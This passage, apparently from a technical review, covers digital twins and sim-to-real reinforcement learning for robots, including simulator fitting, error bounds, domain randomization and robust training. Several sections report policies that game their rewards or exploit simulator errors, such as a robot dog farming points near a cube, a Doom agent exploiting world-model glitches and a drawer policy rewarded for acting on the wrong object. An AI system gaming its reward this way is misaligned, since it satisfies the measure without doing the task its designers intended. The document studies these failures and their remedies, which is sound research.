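In their experiment, the twin overestimated the flow at the first device after every refit. It had no equation for how heavy load on one device made the devices downstream less effective in the "physical" system. The fit compensated by distorting other properties, setting one to 0.8, the highest value allowed, when its true value was 0.5. With all the true values entered instead, the twin's error was almost eight times as large. The best-fitting value of a property may therefore be physically wrong, which is harmless only while conditions stay the same.

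Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins*, describe the usual remedy for missing physics, which is to add a learned correction to the simulator's output:

next state = simulator(state, action) + δ(state, action)

The correction δ can be a small neural network. Identifiability is again the difficulty, because either a change in friction or a change in δ can explain the same recording.

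### Late and missing readings

When the Belfast arm moves at top speed, a camera image that arrives 50 milliseconds late gives a position that is off by 2.1 cm along each axis, which is a larger error than the camera's noise in the table example. The remedy is to timestamp every reading at capture, use it to correct the stored state for that moment, and run the simulator forward again to the present. All the devices need a common clock for this, because if two computers' clocks differ by 20 milliseconds, the software will wrongly treat the difference as a lag in the robot.

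Engineers can measure the delays by experiment. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026), a real robot hand and a simulated one performed the same joint movement. The time shifts that best aligned the two recordings gave separate delays for the joint readings, the position commands and the wrist camera. A training simulator should include these delays, or the agent will practise with more recent information than it will get from the hardware.

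A missing reading is easier to handle because the filter skips the correction and lets the uncertainty grow. If the variance starts at 0.8 and increases by 0.2 per step, it reaches 2.8 after ten steps without a reading, and the gain for the next camera reading is 0.74. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* instead describes software that removes outliers and fills in missing values before the data reaches the twin. This helps programs that need a complete table, but if the filter treats the filled-in values as real measurements, its variance will be too low.

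### Refitting the simulator and retraining the agent

State estimates need an update with every reading, but properties usually don't. Mendez and colleagues refitted their twin every five runs, and between the first fit, after seven runs, and the last, after 52, no property moved by more than about 12 per cent of its permitted range. Alternatively, the filter can estimate a property such as friction continuously, along with the positions. This takes little computation, and Chen and colleagues mention power systems that do it. However, an error in one quantity can distort the estimate of another, so a badly aimed camera can change the friction estimate.

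Refits can also make the simulator less accurate. Mendez and colleagues accepted new values only if they reduced the error on recordings set aside for testing. For systems that can't stop, Chen and colleagues describe a safer arrangement in which the live model stays in use while the software updates an idle copy, tests it on newly arriving data, and switches over only if it passes. Liu and David note that during training the agent can either wait while the twin updates, which is simpler to program, or carry on with the old version, which means the software must handle requests that have become obsolete.

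To train from the present situation, the software starts many simulators at once from the estimated state, and it should vary that state to reflect the uncertainty in the estimate. If an object's position is estimated at 42.4 cm with a standard deviation of 0.9 cm, about two-thirds of the simulators should start with it between 41.5 and 43.3 cm. An agent that always started with the object at exactly 42.4 cm might learn a grasp that works only there. Ensemble and particle filters already provide such a collection of states. Similarly varying friction and mass is called domain randomization.

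Each copy also needs the velocities, any commands still on their way to the motors, and the policy's memory, if it has one. The software should discard impossible combinations, such as a box that overlaps the table. The rollouts then run without corrections, because there are no sensor readings of the future. Mendez and colleagues add artificial sensor noise at this stage and test every policy on the same eight scenarios, so that no policy does better just because its scenarios were easier.

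A changed simulator doesn't always require a new policy. If an object has moved to a position that the agent has practised with, the policy only needs the new coordinates. If a property has changed, the team can run the existing policy a hundred times in the updated simulator and retrain only if the score falls noticeably. This is a better test than the size of the prediction error, which may be only weakly related to how well the whole system performs, according to Chen and colleagues. The benefit of updating can be small. In one of Mendez and colleagues' comparisons, updating the twin while searching for a policy raised the final score from 95.8 to 96.4.

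### Faulty sensors, falsified readings and recordings of people

A filter can reject readings that are too far from the prediction. In the table example, the variances of 4 and 1 add up to 5, so the difference between prediction and reading has a standard deviation of about 2.2 cm. The actual difference of 3 cm is not unusual, but a reading of 55 cm would be almost seven standard deviations from the prediction, and the filter should ignore it unless someone has just moved the object. To handle that case, the software needs a second rule, such as restarting the estimate from the new position when several rejected readings in a row agree with one another.

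Small constant errors are harder to catch. If a knocked camera reads 3 cm too far, the filter shifts its estimate of a resting box's position by 3 cm within a few readings. After that, predictions and readings agree, and the reported uncertainty is small. Detecting the fault then requires independent evidence, such as a second camera, a marker at a known position, or a gripper that closes on empty air. A frozen sensor can seem to be working just as well, although perfectly constant readings are suspicious because real ones always fluctuate a little.

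Ma, Flanigan and Bergés (2025), in *Digital Twin Technologies in Predictive Maintenance*, model the gap between simulated and real readings at each sensor as the sum of three independent, normally distributed errors, caused by sensor drift, the environment and human interaction. They tested the method on a model of a pedestrian bridge, where correcting the simulated data for the estimated gaps reduced the mean squared error by about 17 per cent after five rounds of training. However, the "real" readings came from the same simulation with artificial noise added, so the noise suited the method. The gaps at a sensor also don't show how much each cause contributed, because the sum of three independent, normally distributed errors is itself normally distributed.

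An attacker who falsifies readings can stay below any rejection threshold by shifting them slowly. Published work on sensor-fed simulators contains little about this. Liu and David mention systems that combine blockchains with authentication to make data traceable and hard to alter. They also describe ANGEL, a power-grid twin that models the grid together with its cybersecurity and can check data integrity. Authentication proves that a reading came unaltered from a particular sensor, but if someone holds a lamp to a thermometer, the wrong temperature will still be authenticated. Physical consistency offers a separate check. The power flowing into a junction has to flow out again, so an attacker would have to falsify several meters together to pass. The team should also log which readings went into which version of the simulator, so that it can discard the affected policies if it discovers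 the fraud later.

Sensors also record people. A camera above a workbench films whoever works there, and a household's electricity readings can show when its members are at home. Replacing the recordings with synthetic data doesn't fully protect their privacy. Liu and David warn that synthetic data can still leak information about real people, that formal privacy guarantees can fail if programmers implement them carelessly, and that strong protection can distort the relationships in the data. If the simulator needs only a box's position, the simplest protection is to extract the position and delete the image.

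### Actions that nobody has tried

Even accurate sensors can correct the simulator only for the conditions they have measured. Chen and colleagues point out that live data follows the path the system actually took, so a good match between the simulator and the data may cover only a narrow range of conditions. An agent will leave that range almost as soon as it starts training.

Mendez and colleagues fitted one twin to runs under the constant command and another to runs under the varied commands. Both predicted runs under the constant command about equally well, but under the varied commands the first twin's error was almost five times as large as the second's. Checking the first twin only against routine operation would not have revealed this weakness.

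Better state estimates would not have helped much either. Fitting a twin from the exact true state instead of an estimate reduced its error by only about 6 per cent. The team also used the twin fitted to the varied commands to find the policy with the best simulated score, and the twin overestimated that policy's real score by 31 per cent. Starting the simulation from states estimated from the sensor readings barely changed this prediction. In one run that the team examined closely, the second device extracted almost 40 per cent less power than predicted because the twin had no equation for the loss and so could not predict it from any starting state.

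## How errors in the simulator become failures of the agent

A missing equation like the one in Mendez and colleagues' twin does little harm while a simulator only monitors a machine, because each new sensor reading corrects the result. An agent in training gets no such corrections, and because it seeks high scores, it tends to find situations where the simulator's errors raise its score.

### Four channels for errors

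*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* sorts the differences between a simulator and reality into four channels: observation, action, transition and reward. Aljalbout and colleagues give physical examples.

Observation errors affect what the agent sees. A real depth camera is less accurate at long range and often returns no reading along the edge of an object, but many simulators add the same Gaussian noise everywhere. A policy that learned to find a cup by its clean simulated outline may reach for the wrong place when the real outline has gaps.

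Action errors are differences between the command and what the motors do. Most simulated motors deliver the commanded torque immediately, but real ones lag, and their electronics may not respond to very small commands. An arm that approaches a socket in ever smaller movements could then stop just short of it.

A transition error occurs when the simulator wrongly predicts what happens next. Simulators often save computing time by reducing the contact between a finger and an object to a few points. Real materials deform, and their friction varies with speed, so a grasp that holds in the simulator may slip in reality.

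Reward errors can teach an agent to collect points without completing the task. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues, 2026), a robot dog had to push a cube into a goal. It earned 1 point for each camera image that looked like part of the task and 10 for each image with the cube in the goal. With short training episodes, PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, produced a policy that kept approaching the cube and backing away to collect single points. The same behaviour would earn the same points on a real floor, so comparing simulated reward with real reward would not reveal the problem, and the team has to check separately whether the cube reaches the goal.

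An error in one channel also affects the others. A late grip is an action error, but it changes where the object ends up and therefore the reward. If a robot drops a glass, the cause could be a misjudged position, a slow motor or the wrong friction value, and correcting the friction value won't help if the error came from the camera.

### How small errors add up

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits how far a policy's simulated score can be from its real one. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1:

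|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

V is the policy's expected discounted total of rewards in reality, and V̂ is the same total in the simulator. ε_R is the largest error in the reward for any one step. ε_T is the largest error in the next-state probabilities, measured as an L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the real and simulated probabilities over all possible next states.

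Suppose a robot carries a glass and earns 1 point for every step it keeps hold of it. In reality it has a 0.5 per cent chance of dropping the glass at each step, and in the simulator it never does. The probability of holding on is 0.995 in one and 1 in the other, and the probability of a drop is 0.005 in one and 0 in the other. The two differences of 0.005 add up to an ε_T of 0.01. If the rewards are exact, ε_R is zero, and the lemma gives

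γ = 0.99: 0.99 × 0.01 / (2 × 0.01²) = 49.5, out of a possible 100

γ = 0.9: 0.9 × 0.01 / (2 × 0.1²) = 0.45, out of a possible 10

The same error per step can thus account for half the maximum score in the long task but less than a twentieth in the short one.

The example shows where the formula comes from. At each step, the simulator assigns a probability of 0.005, half of ε_T, to the wrong outcome. When γ is 0.99, a wrong outcome can lose the agent at most all its future reward, which is worth 99 points. The expected loss is therefore up to 0.495 points per step. With this discount factor, a task counts as about 100 steps long, so the total expected loss is up to 49.5 points. Errors do more damage in long tasks because they have more chances to occur and each one can spoil more of what follows. The chance that the real glass has broken while the simulated one is intact is about 5 per cent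 after 10 steps and 39 per cent after 100.

Reward errors are less serious than transition errors. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the transition error grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). The reward error grows only in proportion to the horizon, so an ε_R of 0.01 would add at most 1 point out of 100 in the long task.

### Why the bound is a worst case

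The classical formula counts some errors more than once. A broken glass can't break again, yet the formula charges for a fresh error at every step. Lobel and Parr keep track of the probability that simulator and reality still agree, and arrive at

|V − V̂| ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

This lowers the two results to 33.1 out of 100 and 0.43 out of 10. No general bound can be lower, because the glass example reaches these values exactly. For the first, the simulated robot collects 100 points and the real one 66.9. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that better mathematics can't remove the dependence on the horizon, so further improvement has to come from how engineers train the simulator.

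Mistakes are easier to recover from in most tasks than in carrying a glass. A robot that pushes a box 1 cm too far can see the mistake and push the box back, whereas in the worst case every error is permanent and does as much harm as possible.

The lemma is also hard to apply to a real robot. It needs a limit on the error for every state and action, including those that nobody has tried, but teams usually measure the average error on their recordings. L1 distance is a poor measure for a simulator that makes a single exact prediction. If the simulator puts the box 1 mm from where the real one stops, the two outcomes don't overlap and ε_T takes its maximum value of 2, although the millimetre may not matter. The lemma is therefore more useful for understanding how errors grow with the length of a task than for calculating the gap for a particular robot.

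It also applies to one fixed policy, but training uses the simulator to choose between policies. Lobel and Parr show that choosing between policies doubles the possible loss. In the long task, the simulator could underrate the best policy by 33.1 points and overrate another by the same amount. An agent that relied on the simulator's ratings could then pick a policy up to 66.2 points worse than the best.

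### Why the winning score is too high

When a team chooses the policy with the highest simulated score, that score is likely to overestimate the policy's real performance, even if the simulator is right on average. Suppose 100 policies all succeed in 70 per cent of real attempts, and the simulator's errors in their success rates are independent and follow a bell curve averaging zero, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The highest of the 100 scores is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations too high, so the chosen policy scores about 75 per cent in the simulator but still succeeds in 70 per cent of real attempts. With 10,000 policies, the excess is about 3.9 standard deviations, and the chosen policy scores almost 78 per cent.

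Running the winning agent another thousand times in the same simulator would average out luck, such as easy starting positions, but it wouldn't expose the problem because every run repeats the simulator's errors. The team would need to test the agent on the real system, or at least in a second simulator with different errors.

Selection is still useful when some policies are better than others. If their real success rates also vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, about half of the winner's lead over the average is real. The team gets a better policy than average, though its real success rate is lower than its score.

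In practice, policies from one training run resemble each other and share many of the same errors, so 10,000 of them offer fewer independent chances of a lucky score. But each reinforcement learning update moves the policy in whatever direction raises the simulated score, whether the increase comes from skill or from a simulator error. The agent avoids good actions that the simulator underrates, probably without anyone noticing, and repeats bad actions that it overrates. Errors that would cancel out over random actions therefore inflate the policy's simulated score. Voogd, Allamaa and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simulation to Real World Autonomous Driving using Digital Twin*, call this "simulation-optimization-bias" and list it among the causes of the sim-to-real gap.

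A simulator with inflated scores would still be safe to train in if it ranked policies correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a simulator exploitable if one policy does better than another in reality but worse in the simulator. The paper proves that when policies can vary continuously, every simulator is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as reality does or gives them all the same score. A simulator therefore cannot miss only some of the real differences between policies without also ranking at least one pair backwards. The result still holds if the choice is limited to policies close to the best.

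The proof uses small changes to a policy. If a change raises the simulated score and lowers the real one, the policies before and after it are a reversed pair. Such changes are impossible only if the two scores always rise and fall together, in which case they rank all policies the same way. The theorem covers systems with a finite number of states and actions. It doesn't show that training will find a reversed pair or that the reversal will be large enough to matter.

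### Policies that exploited their simulators

In some cases, training leads an agent to exploit errors in the simulator. The classic example is an agent in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) that played a version of the game Doom in which monsters shoot fireballs across a room and the score is the number of time steps the player survives. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 rounds of random play, trained a world model on them, and then trained a policy entirely inside the world model. In early experiments, the policy found movements that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting in some rollouts and made fireballs go out as they formed in others. These movements had no such effect in the actual game. The policy could find them more easily because it received the world model's internal memory as input.

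Ha and Schmidhuber could adjust how random the world model's predictions were. At the lowest setting, the policy survived for an average of 2,086 steps in the world model but only 193 in the game, fewer than the 210 achieved by random actions. The simulated monsters never fired at this setting, whatever the agent did, so the policy failed because it had nothing to learn, not because it exploited the world model's errors. With more randomness, the monsters fired again and the errors became harder to exploit. At the best setting, the policy survived for 918 steps in the world model and 1,092 in the game.

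Similar failures have since occurred with robots. Amigo and colleagues trained a humanoid robot to grasp a box by its soft handle and lift it, using a world model trained on 16.5 hours of recordings of the real robot. In one simulated rollout, the policy moved the hand into a lifting pose and the box jumped into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed some distance away and the box moved towards it without being touched. The lifting pose probably worked in simulation because, in the recordings, a hand in that pose was usually holding the box.

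Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *PlayWorld*, observed how simulator errors affected a real robot's success rate. They used reinforcement learning to improve a robot arm's policies in two world models. One had learned from human demonstrations, which nearly always succeed, and it tended to show missed grasps as successful. Training in it brought smaller gains and became unstable as the policy exploited these false successes, and success on the real robot fell. The other had learned from recordings of the robot playing with objects unsupervised, including many failures, and training in it improved real success rates by up to 65 per cent. The comparison covered only two tasks, but it is valuable because it ended with trials on hardware.

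*HaWMPO* (2026) describes the same danger for large pretrained robot policies that follow written instructions. If the world model generates an impossible event that resembles success, the policy receives a reward for it, and training reinforces the actions that preceded it. As a remedy, the paper proposes a second model that scores how likely each prediction is to be false.

A faulty reward can teach a policy the wrong behavior even when the physics is real. In *CriticHack* (2026), a robot policy learned to open a drawer using rewards from Robometer, a model that scores camera images against the instruction. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the policy also learned to act on the wrong object, so a higher success rate does not prove that the reward works. The same effect appeared with a second reward model and on a physical robot.

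According to the paper, this happens because training replaces low-scoring attempts with anything that scores higher. Suppose the reward model gives 0.9 for opening the right drawer, 0.6 for opening the wrong one and 0.1 for opening neither. These scores rank the outcomes correctly, but a policy that usually opens neither drawer can improve its score by opening either one, so both outcomes become more common. The reward model would also give 0.6 to a real robot that opened the wrong drawer, so this is not strictly simulator exploitation.

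No one knows how often policies exploit their simulators. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, including policies that broke the intended limits of their training environments. Sixteen of the accounts were new, and the paper says that researchers mostly share such stories informally. The published cases may therefore be a small and unrepresentative sample.

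### Missing data where the new policy goes

A simulator tied to a working machine learns from that machine's logs, and the machine's current controller determines what those logs contain. If a warehouse robot always takes corners at 1 metre per second, a year of logs will contain many thousands of corners at that speed and none at 2 metres per second, where the load might tip over. A new policy rewarded for fast deliveries will soon try 2 metres per second in the simulator, where no recorded data supports the simulator's predictions for that speed. The live sensor feed doesn't help, because it only adds more corners at 1 metre per second.

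*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the simulation lemma that accounts for this coverage problem. The bound has one term for the simulator's error on the recorded data and another for how much the new policy differs from the one that collected the data. Recording more of the same behaviour reduces only the first term.

The problem is less severe for a physics engine, which can simulate a corner at 2 metres per second using the same laws as at 1 metre per second. But engineers fit its friction values to recordings too, and they can learn little about friction during a skid from recordings in which the tyres never skid. Mendez and colleagues' twin, also a physics simulator, had the same weakness after being fitted to routine commands.

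Accidents are the events least represented in the logs, because the present controller exists partly to prevent them. If one run in 10,000 ends in an accident, a log of 1,000 runs has about a 90 per cent chance of containing none. A world model trained on such a log might never predict an accident, so an agent could take more risks in simulation without being penalised. Similarly, Voogd and colleagues say that recordings of human driving lack the critical situations that a car's controller needs for robustness.

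Poor data coverage and the search for high scores make each other worse. The simulator's largest errors are likely to be in situations the sensors haven't recorded, and some of those errors will make an action look better than it is. Training moves the policy towards such actions, and the sensors record their actual effects only after someone has tried the policy on the real machine.

### Would more data or a better simulator solve it?

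A more accurate simulator can make the difference between a useless policy and a good one. Amigo and colleagues repeated their training in a smaller, less accurate world model and tested the resulting policies on three real robots. These policies failed in every attempt. Policies trained by the same general method with the larger world model succeeded in eight or nine out of ten attempts.

The difficulty is how much accuracy a long task needs. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calculates a safe horizon H, the longest effective horizon at which a simulator is guaranteed not to reverse two policies by more than ε points:

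H = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

Here δ is half of ε_T, so it is 0.005 in the glass example. If the team tolerates reversals of up to 1 point, H is about 15 steps. For the same guarantee over 100 steps, ε_T would have to fall from 0.01 to about 0.0002. This is again a worst case. A particular robot may do well far beyond its safe horizon, but only tests can establish that.

Physical simulators can't be improved indefinitely either. Aljalbout and colleagues consider perfect fidelity impractical because friction, sensor noise and delays are too complex to reproduce in full. Shorter time steps reduce the errors that build up over a long task but slow the simulator, leaving fewer rollouts for training. In chaotic systems, such as turbulent air, a tiny error in the starting state eventually ruins the prediction even if the equations are right.

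The benefit of more data depends on what the data contains. Yin and colleagues compared predicted video with real video using LPIPS, which measures how different two images look (lower is better).

| Recordings used for training | Successful attempts | Missed grasps | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations, 6 hours | 0.084 | 0.080 | 0.086 |
| Robot play, 6 hours | 0.082 | 0.066 | 0.074 |
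| Robot play, 30 hours | 0.071 | 0.064 | 0.076 |

With six hours of recordings each, world models trained on demonstrations and on robot play predicted successful attempts almost equally well, but those trained on robot play predicted missed grasps and collisions much better. Five times as much robot play improved predictions of success considerably, those of missed grasps slightly and those of collisions not at all. Extra demonstrations brought only marginal gains overall. Variety alone wasn't enough, since world models trained on recordings of people playing freely with the objects were the worst at predicting how well robot policies would do. Yin and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between human play and what the policies do.

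Reducing a world model's average error can also leave the most important errors unfixed. A team might halve the average and still have a model in which a box jumps into the robot's hand at one particular pose, and a policy can exploit that single error.

The most useful recordings therefore come from the policy that exploits the simulator. Amigo and colleagues ran their exploiting policies on the real humanoid, recorded what happened when the box didn't move, and trained the world model further on those recordings. They did this seven times and collected 4.4 hours of data, about a quarter as much as the original recordings. The final policy lifted the real box in eight of ten attempts. But in every round they had to run a real robot with a policy that they knew relied on false physics. That risk is reasonable with a light box on a table but much greater with a car in traffic.

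## Training a policy that survives the simulator's errors

Amigo and colleagues let a policy that relied on their simulator's false physics control a real humanoid, which exposed the errors. Most other remedies are applied before a policy controls a real system. Some train the policy to tolerate errors, while others make the simulator more accurate or keep the agent out of situations that the simulator predicts badly. Several of these remedies do harm when a team overdoes them.

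### Training in many simulators at once

Domain randomization trains a policy in many versions of the simulator, each with different properties. At the start of every rollout, the software draws a set of properties θ, such as friction, mass and motor delay, from a distribution p chosen by the engineers. It usually keeps them fixed until the rollout ends. Training looks for the policy π with the highest average score:

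J(π) = average of V̂(π, θ), with θ drawn from p

As in the simulation lemma, V̂ is the policy's simulated score, this time in the simulator version with properties θ. A grasp that exploits an error in one version fails in most of the others, so it adds little to the average. But if every version treats the robot's fingers as perfectly rigid, the agent can still exploit that error.

OpenAI's robot hand made the method famous. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a five-fingered hand to turn a block to a requested orientation. They multiplied masses by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 and friction by 0.7 to 1.3, tilted gravity slightly, and varied the lighting, textures and camera positions. They roughly approximated effects missing from the simulator, for example by applying small random forces to the block and occasionally freezing tracking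 markers. The policy then worked on the physical hand without training on it. Training needed 384 computers with 16 processor cores each, which produced about two years of simulated experience per hour.

Engineers still vary much the same properties. *Remember Where You Walk* (2026), a paper on a legged robot that explores mazes, also varies foot size and gravity. It delays the robot's height measurements by up to 60 milliseconds and shifts its position estimate by up to 20 cm.

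### How wide to make the range

Suppose a gripper with two fingers has to lift a half-kilogram glass. If the friction coefficient is μ, each finger must press with at least 2.45/μ newtons, or the glass slips. The agent earns 100 points for a successful lift and loses 2 points per newton of pressing force, because too much force could crack the glass. It can't see the friction and has to choose one force for all attempts. With μ drawn evenly from the training range, the best policies are:

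| Friction in training | Force chosen | Score at μ = 0.5 | Score at μ = 0.3 | Score at μ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | 4.9 N | 90 | −10 (drops it) | −10 (drops it) |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 8.2 N | 84 | 84 | −16 (drops it) |
| 0.05 to 0.6 | 14.9 N | 70 | 70 | −30 (drops it) |

The policy trained at a single friction value is the best of the three on a glass with that friction, but it drops any glass that is slightly more slippery. The policy trained on friction from 0.3 to 0.6 scores 6 points lower at μ = 0.5 but is reliable over that whole range. With the widest range, the gripper presses three times as hard as needed at μ = 0.5 and still drops about a fifth of the glasses from its own training range. Holding those glasses too would take up to 49 newtons on every attempt, which would lower the average score.

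*Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (Chebotar, Handa and colleagues, 2018) reports similar caution in a simulated arm that had to open a drawer. When they varied the cabinet's sideways position with a standard deviation of 2 cm, the arm learned the task. With wider variation, up to 10 cm, it reached the handle but never opened the drawer. In another task, where the robot had to swing a peg on a rope into a hole, wide variation produced many versions that no policy could solve because the peg was too big or the rope too short.

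The best width for the ranges depends on the robot. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three settings for a walking humanoid. The typical error in forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.27 with wide ones and 0.20 with ranges tuned to balance robustness against accuracy.

A brittle policy's score collapses when it is tested just outside its training range. An overcautious policy is harder to spot because it rarely fails, but it performs clearly worse in the nominal simulator, which uses the most likely properties, than a policy trained only there. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends testing policies in the nominal simulator and with settings held back from training. It also warns against drawing implausible combinations of properties, since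 they can teach the policy to ignore differences that matter. A policy that passes these tests may still fail on the robot because, as *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* points out, nothing guarantees that the real system lies within the chosen ranges.

### Using real data to set the range

Widening the randomization range takes no time on the real robot, but measuring the robot can improve the policy more. In *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, Rizvi and Tomar (2026) compared the two approaches on a pendulum. A second simulator stood in for reality, with a pendulum twice as heavy and one and a half times as long as the default. Scores were negative, and closer to zero was better. Without measurements, policies scored between −771 and −717, whatever the width of the range. Ten recorded runs with random motor commands were enough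 to fit the mass and length, and a policy trained at the fitted values scored −344.

Once any measurements had been taken, widening the randomization range lowered the score. Varying both properties by up to 50 per cent around the fitted values lowered it by 165 to 198 points. A very wide range that included the true values didn't make up for missing measurements, and scored −749. These conditions favour measurement because only two numbers were unknown and the simulator's equations were exactly right. Rizvi and Tomar expect randomization to help more on real robots, where no choice of mass and length can reproduce effects such as play in the gears. Even on the pendulum, a wide range helped when the default values were furthest from the truth and no data was available.

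Real data can also set the range itself. Chebotar and colleagues' method, SimOpt, starts with a fairly narrow distribution and repeats a loop:

1. Train a policy in simulators drawn from the current distribution.
2. Run it a few times on the real robot and record what the sensors observe.
3. Run the same policy in thousands of simulators with different properties and compare the observations with the real ones.
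4. Shift the distribution towards the properties that gave the closest match, and return to the first step.

Limiting the size of each shift keeps the new simulators similar to those the policy trained in, because the comparisons would be useless if the policy failed in all the new ones. The real robot has to provide only observations, such as joint angles and the peg's position, and not reward measurements.

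With three real runs per round, a robot arm swung a peg into a hole in 18 of 20 trials after two rounds. Another arm opened a real drawer in all 20 trials after one round. The method saves robot time but needs a lot of computing. Each update of the distribution used 9,600 simulated samples on a cluster of 64 graphics processors. If the mismatch between simulated and real runs stops shrinking while it is still large, the simulator probably lacks an effect that adjusting its properties cannot reproduce.

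### Policies that work out the conditions for themselves

The gripper had to use a compromise force because it didn't know the friction. A policy with memory could press gently, detect the glass slipping and press harder. If it identified the friction perfectly, it could score 90, 84 and 51 in the three columns of the table. Andrychowicz and colleagues gave their policy a memory for this reason. It can use the first moments of an attempt to estimate how heavy the block is or how fast a finger moves, then adjust for the rest.

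Rapid motor adaptation, or RMA, trains this ability explicitly. In simulation, one network compresses the true properties into a short code, which the policy takes as an additional input. A second network learns to reproduce the code from recent movements and commands. On the real robot, the second network replaces the first because the true properties are unavailable.

*Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared RMA with several alternatives on a two-legged robot weighing about 19 kg. The robot had to walk with a 15 kg load or on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.25. The narrow training range covered loads up to 3 kg and friction down to 0.4, while the wide range covered both test conditions. The policies were trained in one physics engine and tested in another, which stood in for reality. The figures are completion rates for a ten-second stretch of walking.

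| Method | With 15 kg load | On slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow randomization | 3% | 54% |
| Wide randomization | 0% | 0% |
| Wide randomization with RMA | 70% | 95% |
| System identification | 96% | 0% |
| World model refitted to recordings | 97% | 99% |

Wide randomization scored zero because the robot walked on its knees. That kept it stable in all its training conditions, but Dai and colleagues required upright walking. With RMA, the robot walked upright when trained on the same wide range, though its success rate with the load varied a lot between training runs.

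RMA's advantage is that it needs no recordings of the new conditions and no retraining. However, the conditions must affect the robot's movements while it still has time to react. A robot that steps onto oil gets its first evidence when a foot slips, so late inference is likely to cause falls just after the load or floor changes.

System identification did very well with the load but failed on the slippery floor. It estimated the friction coefficient at 0.89, more than three times the true value, and the policy trained with that error. Rizvi and Tomar's advice to measure first depends on an accurate measurement, because a poor fit can be worse than a rough guess.

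### Learning a correction to the simulator

The learned correction δ that Chen and colleagues describe adjusts the states a simulator predicts. Aljalbout and colleagues describe other corrections that change the actions that go into the simulator instead. Motor lag is a good place to start, because most simulators leave it out.

An early example is the actuator network that Hwangbo and colleagues trained for the four-legged robot ANYmal in 2019. The network learned to predict a motor's torque from the motor's recent movements and commands, and the physics engine applied that torque. The training data included measured torques, but many humanoid robots have no reliable torque sensors.

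In *Contact-UAN*, Fey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) avoided torque measurements by learning from joint movements alone. They recorded 6.5 minutes of walking on a Unitree G1 humanoid and replayed the commands in the simulator about half a second at a time. They trained a network to correct each commanded joint position, rewarding it when the simulated joints moved like the real ones. They then froze the network and trained new policies in the corrected simulator. The real robot doesn't need the correction, which only makes the simulated motors behave like real ones.

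Starting each replay correctly was difficult. In the simulator, raising the robot by 2 mm roughly halved the force between its feet and the floor, and the network would have learned to compensate for that error instead of the motors' behaviour. Fey and colleagues therefore trained other networks to use the robot's own sensors to estimate the foot position that would reproduce the real contact forces. In a test between two simulators, this raised the share of robots still standing after 20 seconds from 50 to 97 per cent.

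In the hardware tests, the comparison policies had been trained without the correction but with randomized robot properties. The policy from the corrected simulator used 20 per cent less torque at equal running speeds. At a commanded 3 metres per second it kept running, while the comparison policy overheated the motors within seconds. Its error was also 43 per cent lower when the robot pulled on an exercise band with a set force. Further training for higher jumps succeeded with the correction, but without it the robot failed on landing.

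The comparison policy ran at the right speed, so its success rate would not have shown most of its weakness. Teams that suspect their motor model is inaccurate should log torques and temperatures. They can also test the correction on a new kind of movement. A network trained only on walking also predicted the torques of running more accurately.

### Training against the worst case

An average can hide rare disasters. Robust training looks instead for the policy whose worst score is highest:

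maximise over π: the lowest V̂(π, θ) for any plausible θ

Simulating every possibility would take too long, so a second agent can search for the bad ones. Liu and David describe robust adversarial reinforcement learning, in which an adversary learns to disturb the robot, for example by pushing it, while the robot learns to do its task anyway. They report that this makes the policy more robust to changes in mass and friction that it has not encountered before.

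The best worst-case policy depends heavily on which conditions count as plausible. For friction from 0.05 to 0.6, the best worst-case policy for the gripper presses with 49 newtons and scores 2 points on every glass. If the range starts at 0.04, guaranteeing a lift would lose more points than the lift earns, so the best policy is never to lift a glass. If a robot barely moves when the adversary is active, that is therefore a sign that the adversary is too strong. Worst-case training makes sense where a single failure could injure someone and the engineers can justify the limits of the range.

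### Keeping the agent where a world model is reliable

The last row of Dai and colleagues' comparison comes from a world model, which they first trained in a physics engine and then refitted to about 30 minutes of recordings from the test conditions. They then improved the walking policy inside the world model. An agent can exploit more errors in a world model than in a physics engine, so they limited where the agent could go and for how long.

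The first limit is a penalty for uncertainty. The model has several output networks, each trained on a different resampling of the data. They tend to agree where there is plenty of data and differ where there is little. The standard deviation of their predictions, σ, reduces the reward:

adjusted reward = reward − λσ

In simulated tests on the slippery floor, the robot succeeded in 78 per cent of attempts with no penalty, 94 per cent with λ = 1 and 60 per cent with λ = 10. The policy exploited uncertain regions when there was no penalty, and hardly changed from the policy it was meant to improve when the penalty was too strong. The penalty also has no effect when the networks all make the same wrong prediction, which can happen because they share most of their structure and data.

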